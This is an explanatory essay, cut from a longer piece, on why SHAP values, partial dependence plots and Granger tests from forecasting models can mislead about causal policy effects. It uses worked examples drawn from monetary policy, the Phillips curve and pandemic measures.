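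Zhao and Hastie interpreted the curve causally by assuming that pollution does not affect any of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. They trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a Bayesian tree model. In the partial dependence plots, price hardly changed with pollution until the concentration reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then price dropped. This does not fit the smooth relationship that Harrison and Rubinfeld had assumed. The random forest's curves for individual areas were nearly parallel, which suggests that pollution's effect is roughly additive.

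Zhao and Hastie are cautious about this finding. They say their causal assumptions rest only on their subjective judgment, the drop may come from remaining confounding, and pollution may be a proxy for another variable. The Bayesian model also behaved oddly between 0.6 and 0.7, close to the supposed threshold. More generally, they say these plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. Checking the back-door criterion takes knowledge of the subject, and people who collect data for prediction usually neglect it.

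The criterion is easy to get wrong. *Prediction of Workplace Injuries* (2019) cites Zhao and Hastie's result and plots the risk of injury against workers' age, controlling for length of service, which it treats as blocking a back-door path from age to injury. But length of service cannot affect age, and older workers have had more time to build up service. If age affects length of service in this way, the control fails the first part of the criterion.

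### Why one effect does not make a ranking

In the Boston data, houses farther from the employment centres are more expensive on average. Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect of distance, since nothing else in the data is likely to affect a house's location. But in the same random forest, with the other inputs held fixed, greater distance lowers the predicted price, mostly in the areas closest to the centres. They suggest that people like living near work but dislike other features of central districts, such as crime.

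Both curves may be correct, but they can measure different effects. If pollution affects none of the other inputs, its curve shows its total effect. Distance does affect other inputs, so its curve can show at most its direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through them. Ranking pollution and distance together then compares a total effect with a direct one.

Epidemiologists call this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, because medical papers often describe the participants in their first table and list regression coefficients in their second. In *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013), Westreich and Greenland warn against interpreting all those coefficients in the same way. They imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, in which age affects smoking, and both affect infection and stroke. A regression of stroke on HIV, smoking and age gives the total effect of HIV, because smoking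 and age are valid controls for it. But the coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect that operates through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect that operates through smoking or HIV.

A regression can give a valid estimate for one variable and invalid estimates for its controls. This happens here if an unmeasured variable U affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still right, because adjusting for smoking blocks the path through U. The smoking coefficient is wrong even as a direct effect, because U confounds it. The age coefficient is also wrong, because smoking is a collider between age and U, and adjusting for it creates an association between them.

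The same thing can happen with a policy. Let Z be the severity of an outbreak before any response, P the strictness of the government's measures and Y the growth of infections:

P = Z + noise

Y = Z − P + noise

The noise terms are independent of Z and of each other, and average zero. Severity speeds up growth, strictness slows it down, and the government tightens its measures by one unit for each extra unit of severity. With enough data, a linear model that predicts Y from both inputs gives Z a weight of +1 and P a weight of −1. Substituting the first equation into the second shows what happens when someone changes Z and the government responds as usual:

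Y = Z − (Z + noise in P) + noise in Y = noise in Y − noise in P

Z has dropped out. A more severe outbreak leads to stricter measures that exactly cancel its effect.

| Input | Slope of partial dependence | Average change in Y from raising the input by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity Z | +1 | 0 |
| Strictness P | −1 | −1 |

The model is exactly right, it has all the relevant inputs, and there is no unmeasured confounding. Its estimate for P is correct because Z is a valid control for P, but its estimate for Z is not the total effect of Z, because the model controls for P, which Z affects. If Z and both noise terms are standard normal, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.80 for Z and 1.13 for P. An analyst who read the ranking as a list of total effects would conclude that severity (Z) matters about 70% as much as policy (P), although changing severity has no effect on the outcome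 on average.

Removing an input does not solve the problem. A model with Z alone correctly gives it a weight of zero, but a model with P alone gives P a weight of −0.5 instead of −1 because it does not adjust for severity. No single set of inputs gives the total effects of both P and Z. *Reflection on modern methods* discusses regression and machine learning and notes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model.

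A ranking of inputs can compare their total effects only if, for each input, all the others are valid controls, so no input can affect another. Fan and colleagues' data could hardly meet this condition. Mass testing affects contact tracing by finding the infected people whose contacts tracers follow up, and each row also included the number of new cases, which the measures were meant to reduce.

The ranking could coherently be read as comparing direct effects instead, but this requires controlling for whatever confounds each input's direct effect. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (Hünermund and Louw, 2020) shows how easily that fails. In its simulation of 1,000 observations, a control variable affected the treatment but had no direct effect on the outcome. The control also shared an unmeasured cause with another variable that did affect the outcome. The regression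 estimated the treatment's effect as 0.97, close to the true value of 1, but gave the control a coefficient of 0.54. That coefficient matches neither the control's direct effect of zero, which Hünermund and Louw compare it with, nor its total effect of 1, which runs through the treatment.

They recommend leaving the coefficients of controls out of the results unless the regression includes all relevant causes of the outcome. Of the 724 papers with regression models that they found in two management journals, 340 interpreted the coefficients of controls. Westreich and Greenland would also accept a table of total effects if each came from a model with its own controls. For policies, that would mean analyzing each one separately rather than ranking the inputs to a single forecasting model.

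Direct effects may also be of little use to a government. The direct effect of mass testing, with contact tracing held fixed, excludes the benefit of finding more people to trace. Westreich and Greenland note that holding variables fixed can describe combinations that nobody would consider in reality.

### Plots that follow a causal graph

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose a way to get both total and direct effects from one model. The analyst supplies a causal model of the inputs, with a graph and equations for how each input depends on the others. To plot the total dependence on an input, the software sets it to a chosen value in every row, uses the equations to update the other inputs, and feeds the altered rows to the forecasting model. It then averages the predictions and repeats this for other values. For a direct dependence plot, it keeps the other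 inputs at their observed values.

In the outbreak example, raising Z by one unit also raises P by one unit, so the prediction does not change and the total dependence plot for Z is flat. The direct plot has a slope of +1.

Loftus and colleagues prove that their direct plot is always identical to partial dependence. They call this the first universally valid causal interpretation of partial dependence. They say its most important limitation is that it applies to the model's output and not necessarily to the real outcome. Either plot can be read as an effect on the real outcome only if the model is accurate and its inputs account for confounding.

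The two plots can show opposite trends on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells and took the causal graph from earlier research. Partial dependence and SHAP both showed the predicted level of one protein falling as another protein, PKA, increased. When the other proteins could respond to PKA as the graph specified, the predicted level rose.

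Even when the causal graph is correct, an explanation can give the wrong causal effect if the model is poor. In a simulated example, parents' income increases school funding, which raises graduates' salaries, but income lowers salaries if funding stays the same. A random forest trained on these data predicted that salaries would rise with income even when funding stayed the same, and the plot of this relationship reproduced the error.

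The graph may also be wrong, and different graphs can give different plots for the same model. If analysts are unsure whether income affects school funding, Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves under both assumptions and showing the range between them. This range covers only the graphs the analysts included, and it is not a confidence interval.

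## Confounding when policy responds to the outcome

In the outbreak example, the government tightened its measures when severity rose, but the model still recovered the effect of the measures because severity was one of its inputs. Real governments act on what they expect to happen, which few datasets record. A health ministry closes schools because its advisers expect full hospitals in three weeks, and a central bank raises interest rates because its staff expect inflation to rise. The conditions behind these expectations are a confounder because they affect both the policy and the outcome. Better administration would not remove this confounding, since governing well requires responding to those conditions.

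*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) gives the example of policing. Cities send more police to places with more crime, so a model may correctly predict more crime where there are more police. The paper calls it a "disastrous causal error" to conclude from this that fewer police would mean less crime.

Central banks document this behavior unusually well. Pang and Shiamptanis (2024) used the data and forecasts that Bank of Canada staff had at the time to estimate how the Bank changes its interest rate when inflation departs from the 2% target or output departs from the economy's potential. According to a 2026 news report, Wealth Professional's *Bank of Canada warns it may tighten into weakness*, the Bank considered a rate of 2.25% right for keeping inflation near the target as long as its forecasts held. In remarks covered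 by the same report, the Bank's Sharon Kozicki said that in a weak economy with inflation above target, the Bank might cut by less than usual, hold its rate or even raise it.

Leeper, Sims and Zha (1996) found that much of the variation in US monetary policy was a systematic reaction to the economy. They point out that good policy should respond to the economy, but that these responses are also why we can learn so little about the policy's effects from historical data.

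### The omitted-variable formula

Let P be the strictness of a policy, U the expected severity of the problem and Y the outcome, each measured from its average. Suppose that

Y = βP + γU + noise

and that the noise is unrelated to P and U. Raising P by one unit changes Y by β, which is the causal effect. An analyst with no record of U can only fit a line to P and Y. With enough data, its slope is

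Cov(P, Y) / Var(P)

= [β Var(P) + γ Cov(P, U)] / Var(P)

= β + γδ, where δ = Cov(P, U) / Var(P)

The second line substitutes the equation for Y, and the noise drops out because it is unrelated to P. δ is the slope of a line that predicts U from P. If the analyst sees a policy that is one unit stricter, they should expect conditions to be worse by δ.

The product γδ is the omitted-variable bias. If severity makes the outcome worse and the government responds to severity, γ and δ are both positive. A policy that reduces harm then looks less effective than it is, and if γδ is larger than the true benefit, the policy looks harmful.

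### A worked example

Suppose expected severity U has a variance of 1, and the government sets P = U + e. The term e covers everything else that influences the decision, such as politics or delay, and has a variance of 0.25. The outcome is

Y = 2U − P + noise

so the policy's true effect is −1. All the variables are normally distributed. The variance of P is 1.25 and its covariance with U is 1, which makes δ equal to 0.8. A model that has only P as an input therefore gives it a coefficient of −1 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6.

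The analyst might add a proxy for U, for example a survey of professional forecasters, that equals U plus an independent error with variance s. The formula still holds if δ is now the coefficient of P in a regression of U on both inputs. P is itself a noisy measurement of U, with an error variance of 0.25. The best prediction weights each measurement in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance, which gives

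δ = 4 / (1 + 4 + 1/s)

The 4 is P's weight, 1/s is the proxy's, and the 1 comes from the variance of U itself.

| Inputs | δ | Coefficient of P | Mean absolute SHAP value of P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P alone | 0.80 | +0.60 | 0.54 |
| P and a proxy with error variance 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | 0.30 |
| P and a proxy with error variance 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| P and U itself | 0 | −1.00 | 0.89 |

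The sign changes only when the proxy's error variance is below one third, which means its correlation with U is above about 0.87. The policy still looks harmful when the correlation is 0.71 (the second row).

For a week in which the policy is one unit stricter than average, SHAP gives P a marginal Shapley value equal to its coefficient, which is +0.60, +0.33, −0.11 or −1.00, depending on the model. Each value correctly describes how its model uses P, but only the last is the effect of the policy. A more flexible learner would not help, because the average of Y among weeks with a given P is in fact 0.6P.

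The ranking is even less informative than the individual values. As the proxy improves, the policy's mean absolute SHAP value falls from 0.54 to 0.10, and an analyst could reasonably conclude that the policy never mattered. With U itself in the model, the value rises to 0.89.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sign

Inputs unrelated to the confounding can also make forecasts more accurate, so the improvement from each row of the table to the next doesn't show that the coefficient can be trusted. Suppose all the noise in Y comes from weather, which is unrelated to U and P and contributes 8.75 of Y's total variance of 10.

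A model with P and the weather as inputs explains 92% of the variation in Y, but its coefficient on P is +0.6, when the correct value is −1. A model with P and U as inputs has the correct coefficient but explains only 12.5% of the variation. Choosing the model with the higher test accuracy would therefore mean choosing the one with the wrong sign on P.

Testing on new data does not expose the error as long as the government keeps reacting as before. For an observer forecasting Y from the government's actions, +0.6 is the right number, because a strict policy indicates that the government expects trouble. But the government learns nothing new about U from its own decision, so +0.6 is the wrong number for it to use.

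scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* has a similar demonstration with 10,000 simulated workers. Ability raises both the chance of getting a college degree and the hourly wage. A linear regression with every cause of wages as an input explains 97.5% of the variation in wages on test data and recovers the true effect of a degree. Leaving out ability lowers this only to 96.8%, but the estimated effect of a degree is now too large. The page warns that the same bias can affect any type of model.

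### The price puzzle

Economists faced this problem long before anyone used SHAP. Many study monetary policy with a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from past values of all the variables. Stock and Watson fitted three-variable VARs to quarterly US data from 1960 to 2000 on inflation, unemployment and the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers). They consider VARs reliable for forecasting, but think VARs alone can't separate causation from correlation.

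An unexpected rise in interest rates should lower prices, or at least slow their growth, but in US data prices tend to go up afterwards. Economists call this the price puzzle, as Balke and Emery explain in their work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In an example by Estrella (2015), the response stays positive for several quarters. The puzzle is not specific to one technique, since Leeper and Roush (2003) list studies that found it in simple correlations, in regressions on past interest rates, in several kinds of VAR, and in work based on historical documents.

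Christopher Sims proposed the best-known explanation in 1992. According to Estrella, Sims conjectured that central banks have information about future inflation that a simple VAR leaves out. *The price puzzle*, a Bank of England paper, explains that if a central bank raises rates because it expects inflation, an analyst without that information will mistake the reaction for an independent change in policy, and the inflation that follows for its result. This is the first row of the table, with U as the inflation the bank expects.

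Sims suggested adding commodity prices to the VAR as a proxy for the missing expectations, and many researchers did so. Hanson (2004), in *The price puzzle reconsidered*, tested this reasoning with a number of other indicators. If Sims was right, the indicators that forecast inflation best should also have been the best at removing the puzzle. Hanson found little correlation between how well an indicator forecast inflation and how well it removed the puzzle. The puzzle also appeared mainly in the period from 1959 to 1979, when most indicators, including commodity prices, could not remove it.

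This weakens the standard explanation without refuting it, because an indicator can forecast inflation well and still be a poor record of what the Federal Reserve was reacting to. The weather in the example above is an extreme case. A rival explanation is that the price rise is real, because higher interest rates raise firms' borrowing costs and firms pass these on to customers. However, according to *The price puzzle*, models with this cost channel do not produce the price rise empirically. Whichever explanation is right, an input's usefulness for forecasting was a poor guide to whether including it would correct the sign.

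Coding the policy variable more carefully may not remove the confounding. Christina and David Romer read the Federal Reserve's records and marked the periods in which it had tightened policy in response to inflationary pressure. But Leeper (1997) showed that past economic data predict this variable too, so it still reflects reactions to the economy. The changes that those data could not predict did not have effects resembling those of monetary policy either. Studies of pandemic measures usually rely on similar documentary coding, and dating a lockdown accurately does not separate its effects from those of the conditions that prompted it.

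### Friedman's thermostat

A policy that works very well may show no relationship with its target. Canadian economist Nick Rowe, in a blog post quoted by The American Prospect, illustrated this with a car on a hilly road. The driver presses the gas pedal going uphill and eases off going downhill, so the speed stays constant. A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the pedal and the hills change while the speed does not, and could conclude that neither affects it.

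Rowe named the idea after Milton Friedman, who had compared the Federal Reserve to a thermostat. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) likened US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good thermostat. Friedman meant to praise the Federal Reserve, but his figures also illustrate the statistical problem. The velocity of money (how often each dollar changes hands) rose to nearly 20% above its trend by 1997 and then fell back. The Federal Reserve held growth in the money supply to 3.2% a year during the rise and allowed 7.5% during the fall, and inflation stayed low and stable throughout. Money growth would therefore have done little to help a model trained on those years forecast inflation, although Friedman believed that money growth determined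 it.

In the worked example, a government that wanted to keep Y at zero and could see U exactly would set P = 2U. The outcome would then be

Y = 2U − 2U + noise = noise

and a model with P as its only input would give it a coefficient of zero. Recording U would not help here. Because P is always exactly twice U, the formulas 2U − P, P − 2U and 0 all make the same prediction in every row, and the data cannot show which is right. This is a failure of overlap: in comparable conditions, the policy never varied. Everything that the earlier example revealed about the policy came from e, the part of P that was not a response to U. Economists who want the effect of interest rates therefore look for a real counterpart of e, such as rate changes that surprised financial markets.

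The thermostat argument does not show that a policy with no visible effect is working, because a useless policy would also be uncorrelated with its target. Friedman also based his credit to the Federal Reserve on a theory linking money to prices and on the contrast with the decades before. He qualified this credit by noting that central banks in several other countries had improved at about the same time.

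*Monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017), a blog post, applies the argument to forecasting. It discusses a report in which researchers found that measures of expected inflation did not help to forecast changes in inflation. The researchers thought this was probably a side effect of the Federal Reserve's success in stabilizing expectations, and did not conclude that expectations were unimportant. A low importance score for expectations in a forecasting model would be ambiguous for the same reason.

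### Why the Phillips curve is hard to see

The Phillips curve is the relationship between lower unemployment and higher inflation. In recent decades it has been hard to find in national data, and economists have debated whether it has flattened or disappeared. *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (McLeay and Tenreyro, 2019) showed that a competent central bank would make the curve hard to find even if the relationship had never changed.

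Their model uses output, but the argument is the same with unemployment. Let π be inflation above its target, x unemployment above its normal level, and c a cost shock such as a jump in oil prices. Suppose the Phillips curve is

π = −0.5x + c

and the central bank, which can influence x, wants to keep both π and x close to zero. Say it minimizes π² + 0.25x². A boom in demand lowers unemployment and raises inflation, and the bank can cure both at once by raising interest rates. If it does so in time, the boom leaves no mark on the data, although booms and slumps are exactly what would have traced out the curve.

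A cost shock forces a choice. Setting the derivative of the bank's objective to zero gives −π + 0.5x = 0, or

π = 0.5x

If oil prices would have added one point to inflation, the bank lets unemployment rise by one point and accepts half a point of extra inflation. Inflation and unemployment then rise together in the data, with a slope of +0.5, even though the true Phillips curve still has a slope of −0.5. Real central banks make mistakes and act with a delay, so some demand shocks still affect inflation and unemployment, which lowers the observed slope. Depending on the mix of shocks, that slope can be positive, negative or zero.

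McLeay and Tenreyro also looked at US cities, because the Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country and cannot offset a boom in a single city. The Phillips curve was easier to see in the city data.

### A Canadian Phillips curve from SHAP values

In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, published in July 2026, Louis Agyekum of the University of Ottawa tries to recover a Phillips curve from a forecasting model. The study uses 172 monthly observations each of Canada's unemployment rate and consumer price inflation, from January 2012 to April 2026. The inputs to the tree-based models were the previous twelve months of both series and indicators for the calendar month. They did not include the Bank of Canada's interest rate or forecasts, oil prices, or any measure of expected inflation.

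Agyekum then applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model that forecasts inflation one month ahead. Last month's inflation was the most important input, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.57. The most important unemployment inputs scored about 0.05 each. The SHAP values stayed roughly flat, rising slightly, as last month's unemployment rate went from 5% to 6.5%. They then fell, reaching about −0.25 to −0.30 when unemployment was above 10%, which happened only in 2020. A random forest gave a similarly shaped curve.

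Agyekum interprets this curve as a "data-driven, nonlinear analogue to the structural Phillips curve" and contrasts it with US research, in which the curve is steepest when unemployment is low. But he warns that the steep part depends on a few pandemic months, and he lists as a limitation that the result is "not a structural causal estimate".

That limitation is more serious than its place near the end of a list suggests. Throughout the period, the Bank of Canada was trying to keep inflation at 2%, and inflation averaged 2.29%. Under McLeay and Tenreyro's argument, a central bank that targets inflation would produce a flat or slightly rising curve at ordinary rates of unemployment even if the Phillips curve holds. The SHAP plot would look the same in an economy without a Phillips curve, so it is not evidence that the curve is flat. The steep part of the plot is also confounded by the pandemic,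 which closed workplaces and cut spending at the same time, so inflation could have fallen in those months even if unemployment had no effect on it.

Agyekum's literature review cites research on US states by Hazell and colleagues, who attribute part of the apparent flattening to the way monetary policy responds to the economy. But the SHAP analysis does not adjust for that response.

The robustness checks do not address this confounding either. Two tree-based models trained on the same inputs are missing the same confounders, so their agreement does not rule out confounding. Agyekum also reversed the model to predict unemployment from inflation and again found a broadly negative relationship, but a common cause of both would produce associations in both directions. In a separate linear test, past unemployment did not significantly improve forecasts of inflation at any lag up to twelve months.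 That could mean unemployment has no effect on inflation, or that the Bank was offsetting the effect.

Another problem is that Agyekum applied SHAP to boosted trees that forecast one month ahead. Boosted trees forecast well at six and twelve months, but at one month their typical error on new data was 0.92 percentage points, against 0.49 for ARIMA, a standard linear model that used only past inflation. The version he explained was fitted to all the data and reproduced 99.9% of the variation in its training months. Agyekum says this is not evidence of forecasting accuracy, but he takes it as a sign that the model is well specified. Given the error on new months, it looks more like overfitting, and some of the curve's shape may be noise.

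Adding the Bank's interest rate as an input would not remove all the confounding, because changes in demand affect unemployment directly as well as through the Bank's response. The SHAP values for the interest rate could then show the price puzzle.

### Would more inputs solve the problem?

Defenders of the causal reading could reply that a modern forecasting model may have hundreds of inputs instead of two, and that these probably reflect, at least indirectly, anything the government reacted to.

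This can be true. Suppose the analyst in the worked example has k proxies for U, each with an independent error of variance 1. Together they are as good as one proxy with error variance 1/k, and the coefficient of P becomes

−1 + 8 / (5 + k)

Three proxies bring the estimate to zero, ten bring it to −0.47, and a hundred bring it to −0.92. If the errors really are independent, enough proxies will solve the problem.

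But economic indicators tend to miss the same things. If none of the published series includes what ministers heard in a private briefing, all the proxies share an error, and averaging them does not remove it. With a shared error of variance 0.5, the estimate never falls below +0.14, however many proxies the analyst adds. A dataset can also contain less information than its number of columns suggests. Agyekum's model had up to 35 inputs, all of them from two series and the calendar.

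Some additional inputs make the bias worse. Suppose the electoral calendar accounts for 0.2 of e's variance of 0.25 and affects the outcome only through the policy. If the analyst adds the calendar to the model with P, the remaining variation in P is almost entirely a response to U. The coefficient of P rises from +0.6 to +0.90, further from the true −1. Forecasts still improve, because the variance left unexplained by omitting U falls from 0.80 to 0.19. An automatic procedure that selects inputs by forecasting accuracy would therefore keep the calendar.

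D'Amour and colleagues argued that more inputs also make overlap harder to achieve. In the thermostat case, even a perfect record of U is useless. Double machine learning uses flexible models to adjust for many measured variables, but like ordinary regression, it requires the confounders to be among them.

The analyst's time is better spent finding out what information the government used when it decided. One variable of this kind, such as the staff forecasts in Pang and Shiamptanis, could reduce the bias more than a hundred public indicators. Even then, the analyst has to assume that the decision-makers did not act on anything else that also affected the outcome.

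## Lagged outcomes and variables that policy itself changes

The models in the central bank examples went wrong because they left out what the bank expected. Including an input can also hide a policy's effect, if the policy has already changed that input. For example, last week's infections and the distances people travel are excellent predictors of next week's infections. But a stay-at-home order has much of its effect through them, so a model that includes them attributes less to the order.

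### Past values of the outcome

Infections and prices change gradually, so the latest value, which analysts call a lagged outcome, is usually the best single predictor of the next one. In Agyekum's model, last month's inflation had more than ten times the SHAP importance of any unemployment input.

Suppose an outcome follows the equation

Y(t) = 0.8 Y(t−1) − P(t−1) + noise

Here t counts weeks, Y is the outcome's distance from its normal level, and P is 1 when the policy is in force. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to anything earlier. Each week, 80% of the previous week's distance remains, and the policy lowers Y by 1. If Y starts at 0 and the government introduces the policy permanently, the average outcome changes as follows.

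| Weeks in force | Average Y | Part from last week's Y | Part from the policy input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.80 | −0.80 | −1 |
| 5 | −3.36 | −2.36 | −1 |
| 10 | −4.46 | −3.46 | −1 |
| Long run | −5.00 | −4.00 | −1 |

The decline stops when Y = 0.8Y − 1, which gives Y = −5. A model that forecasts one week ahead and has learned the equation perfectly attributes 1 of those 5 points to the policy and 4 to the lagged outcome, even though the lagged outcome is low only because of the policy.

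Now suppose half the places in a group have had the policy for years and the other half have never had it. The lagged outcome ranks far ahead of the policy, with a mean absolute SHAP value of at least 2 compared with 0.5, although the policy is the only systematic difference between the two halves.

The ranking also depends on how far ahead the model forecasts. If the policy doesn't change in the meantime, the same equation implies

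Y(t+10) = 0.11 Y(t) − 4.46 P(t) + noise

The policy's coefficient is now more than four times as large, though nothing about the policy is different.

An analyst can recover the long-run effect from the one-week model by dividing −1 by 1 − 0.8, which gives −5. Blackwell and Glynn (2018) call this quantity the long-run multiplier in the *Supplemental Information* to a paper on repeated measurements. Feeding each forecast back into the model with P fixed at 1 gives the same answer. But the result is sensitive to the coefficient of the lagged outcome. If that coefficient were estimated at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimated long-run effect would be −10. The calculation also requires the one-week equation to be causally right, and importance scores don't include it.

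### Why leaving out the lagged outcome may not help

Dropping Y(t−1) from the model would stop that variable from absorbing the policy's effect, and the policy's coefficient in the group of places just described would then be the correct −5. But governments usually respond to recent outcomes, which makes Y(t−1) a confounder as well as a result of earlier policy.

Let P now measure strictness, and suppose the government sets P(t) = 0.3 Y(t) + e(t), where e is unrelated to the outcome and has a variance of 0.25. If the noise in Y has a variance of 1, the variance of P is 0.4 and its covariance with Y is 0.5. With P(t−1) as the only input, its coefficient is

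0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 − 1 = 0

The policy seems to do nothing. With the lagged outcome included, the coefficient is −1, which is correct for the following week but not for the long run.

*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) describes the same dilemma. Controlling for the lagged outcome biases the estimated effect of earlier policy, because that policy changed the lagged outcome, while omitting it biases the estimated effect of current policy. Blackwell and Glynn's *How to Make Causal Inferences with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data* warns that popular regression models give valid estimates of lagged effects only under very strong assumptions. Methods designed for confounders that past policy has changed can avoid the dilemma, but they require their own assumptions.

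*Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) argues for keeping the lagged outcome. In its example, a policy has effects of 1, 1.2 and 0.5 in three successive periods, on top of whatever persists from the period before. A regression without the lagged outcome estimates only the first effect correctly, because its later estimates also include the persisting part. Whether that part should be included depends on the question. A ministry that wants to know how far its order has reduced infections by the third month should include it.

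### Mobility as an input

A stay-at-home order works mainly by keeping people at home, so mobility is a mediator of its effect. Mobile phone data show quickly whether people stay home, which makes mobility a very useful input for a forecast.

Let S be 1 where an order is in force, and let M be the percentage change in mobility from normal. F stands for the public's own caution, which nobody has recorded. It averages zero and is unrelated to the order. Suppose that

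M = −30S − 10F

R = 1.5 + 0.02M − 0.1S − 0.1F + noise

The order lowers R by 0.6 through mobility and by 0.1 in other ways, so in total it brings R down from 1.5 to 0.8. A model with the order as its only input gives it the correct coefficient, −0.7. Adding mobility makes the forecasts more accurate because mobility also reveals how cautious people are. Solving the first equation for F and substituting it into the second gives the model's new equation:

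R = 1.5 + 0.03M + 0.2S + noise

The order now has a positive coefficient, as if it raised R. This happens because, when two places have equally low mobility but only one has an order, people in the other are staying at home by choice. They are probably more cautious in other ways too, such as wearing masks. Mobility is a collider as well as a mediator here, since the order and caution both affect it.

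If caution worked only through mobility, the order's coefficient would be −0.1, which is its correct direct effect but only a seventh of its total effect. *Incorporating Auxiliary Variables to Improve the Efficiency of Time-Varying Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) derives this kind of shrinkage for time-varying treatments.

Real forecasting models combine such inputs. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google model for US states and counties. The model divides the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and hospitalised, and estimates how quickly people move between them. Its inputs include a mobility index, school closures, bans on gatherings and shelter-in-place orders. Its forecasts of deaths were more accurate than those of most rival models.

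The learned weights for transmission were strongly positive for mobility and strongly negative for the three measures. The measures' weights were largest after a few days, which the researchers took as a sign that the measures work with a lag. They called these findings "rough insights" that ignore collinearity, the correlation among the inputs. Even without collinearity, the weight on a shelter-in-place order would exclude any effect the order had by reducing mobility.

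Running the model with an order switched on would not necessarily restore that part. For forecasts further ahead, the model needs future values of mobility, which it predicts from past mobility alone, so switching on the order does not change predicted mobility.

### Two years of forecasts in Cyprus

Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios (2025), in *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources*, tested which data helped forecast infections in Cyprus. They used daily records from October 2020 to December 2022 and trained XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, to predict cases on each of the next seven days. The inputs included the previous week's cases, hospital figures, weather, the average number of vaccinations per day, and a stringency index of how strict the government's measures were.

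To measure the value of each kind of data, they removed it, trained the model again and compared the errors on later data. They repeated this for three splits of the records into training and test periods. The table gives the mean error as a percentage of actual cases, first for single days and then for the seven-day total.

| Test period | Forecast | All selected inputs | Without vaccinations | Without stringency index |
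| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Single days | 24.9 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| First | Weekly total | 20.7 | 17.7 | 27.2 |
| Second | Single days | 26.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| Second | Weekly total | 14.5 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| Third | Single days | 25.0 | 22.8 | Not tested |
| Third | Weekly total | 17.8 | 15.9 | Not tested |

Adding vaccination data did not improve the forecasts, and it made them worse in the first and third periods. The stringency index clearly improved the forecasts in the first period. In the second, it improved the forecast of the weekly total but not those of single days. The researchers concluded that vaccination data had no predictive power and that the index was valuable.

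We would expect the vaccination result even if vaccines had prevented many infections, so these results don't show that restrictions worked and vaccines did not. Earlier vaccinations would already have lowered the previous week's cases, which the model also had as inputs. As Komodromos and colleagues point out, vaccines take weeks to produce immunity, so this week's doses can hardly affect next week's cases. The input also counted doses given rather than people protected, and daily doses fall towards zero when a campaign ends, even though the protection doesn't disappear.

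The result for the stringency index is no better evidence of an effect. If governments tighten measures when they expect a wave, the index helps predict that wave, and it would improve forecasts even if the measures did nothing. Like permutation importance, a fall in forecast error also doesn't show the direction of an effect.

The index never changed in the third test period, so Komodromos and colleagues left it out of the comparison. This was sensible for a study of forecasting, but a constant policy can still prevent infections every day.

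### Granger causality

Economists had a formal version of this with-and-without comparison long before the pandemic. Clive Granger proposed it in 1969 as a test of whether one time series causes another. In the definition that Bodik and Pasche (2024), in *Granger Causality in Extremes*, give, P Granger-causes Y with respect to other variables Z if, at some time t,

Y(t+1) is not independent of P(t), P(t−1), …

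given Y(t), Y(t−1), … and Z(t), Z(t−1), …

In other words, past values of P help predict the next value of Y even when past values of Y and Z are already known. The usual test is to fit one model with past values of P and one without, then check whether including them improves the prediction by more than chance would explain. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) notes that people often call this "predictive causality".

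Bodik and Pasche stress that Granger causality is not causality in the sense of an intervention. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) lists three assumptions that would justify a causal reading.

1. **No hidden common causes.** Z must include everything that affects both the policy and the outcome. The fact that P comes first does not ensure this, because governments act on forecasts.
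2. **No instantaneous effects.** Every effect must take at least one time step. In monthly data, a government can respond to rising infections and reduce them within the same month, and the test can't separate the two. *Inferring causation from time series in Earth system sciences* also lists series recorded too infrequently as a known weakness of the method.
3. **Full use of past information.** The forecasts must be the best possible ones given the histories of all the variables. *Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) points out that nobody can achieve this in practice, so each result depends on the chosen variables and the form of the model.

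The argument also depends on a condition called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. A government that adjusts policy to fully offset shocks, like Friedman's thermostat, would violate it.

In the worked example with the lagged outcome, all these conditions hold, and the test correctly finds that P affects Y. But this result comes from the one-week effect, and the test doesn't estimate the −5. Even when its assumptions hold, the test can also miss a real effect, because it detects only effects that don't pass through the other variables in the model. Suppose an order reduces mobility one week later, mobility affects infections the week after that, and the order has no other effect. If Z includes mobility, the order's history adds nothing to the forecast, so the order does not Granger-cause infections, although it reduces them.

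### Granger tests and importance scores

The comparison in Cyprus was close to a Granger test because the researchers retrained the model without the input. Researchers usually compute importance scores without retraining the model.

| | Granger test | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it compares | Errors of two models | Errors of one model before and after shuffling | Predictions of one model |
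| Other inputs | Always known | Always known | Known in some combinations and not in others |
| Requires actual outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

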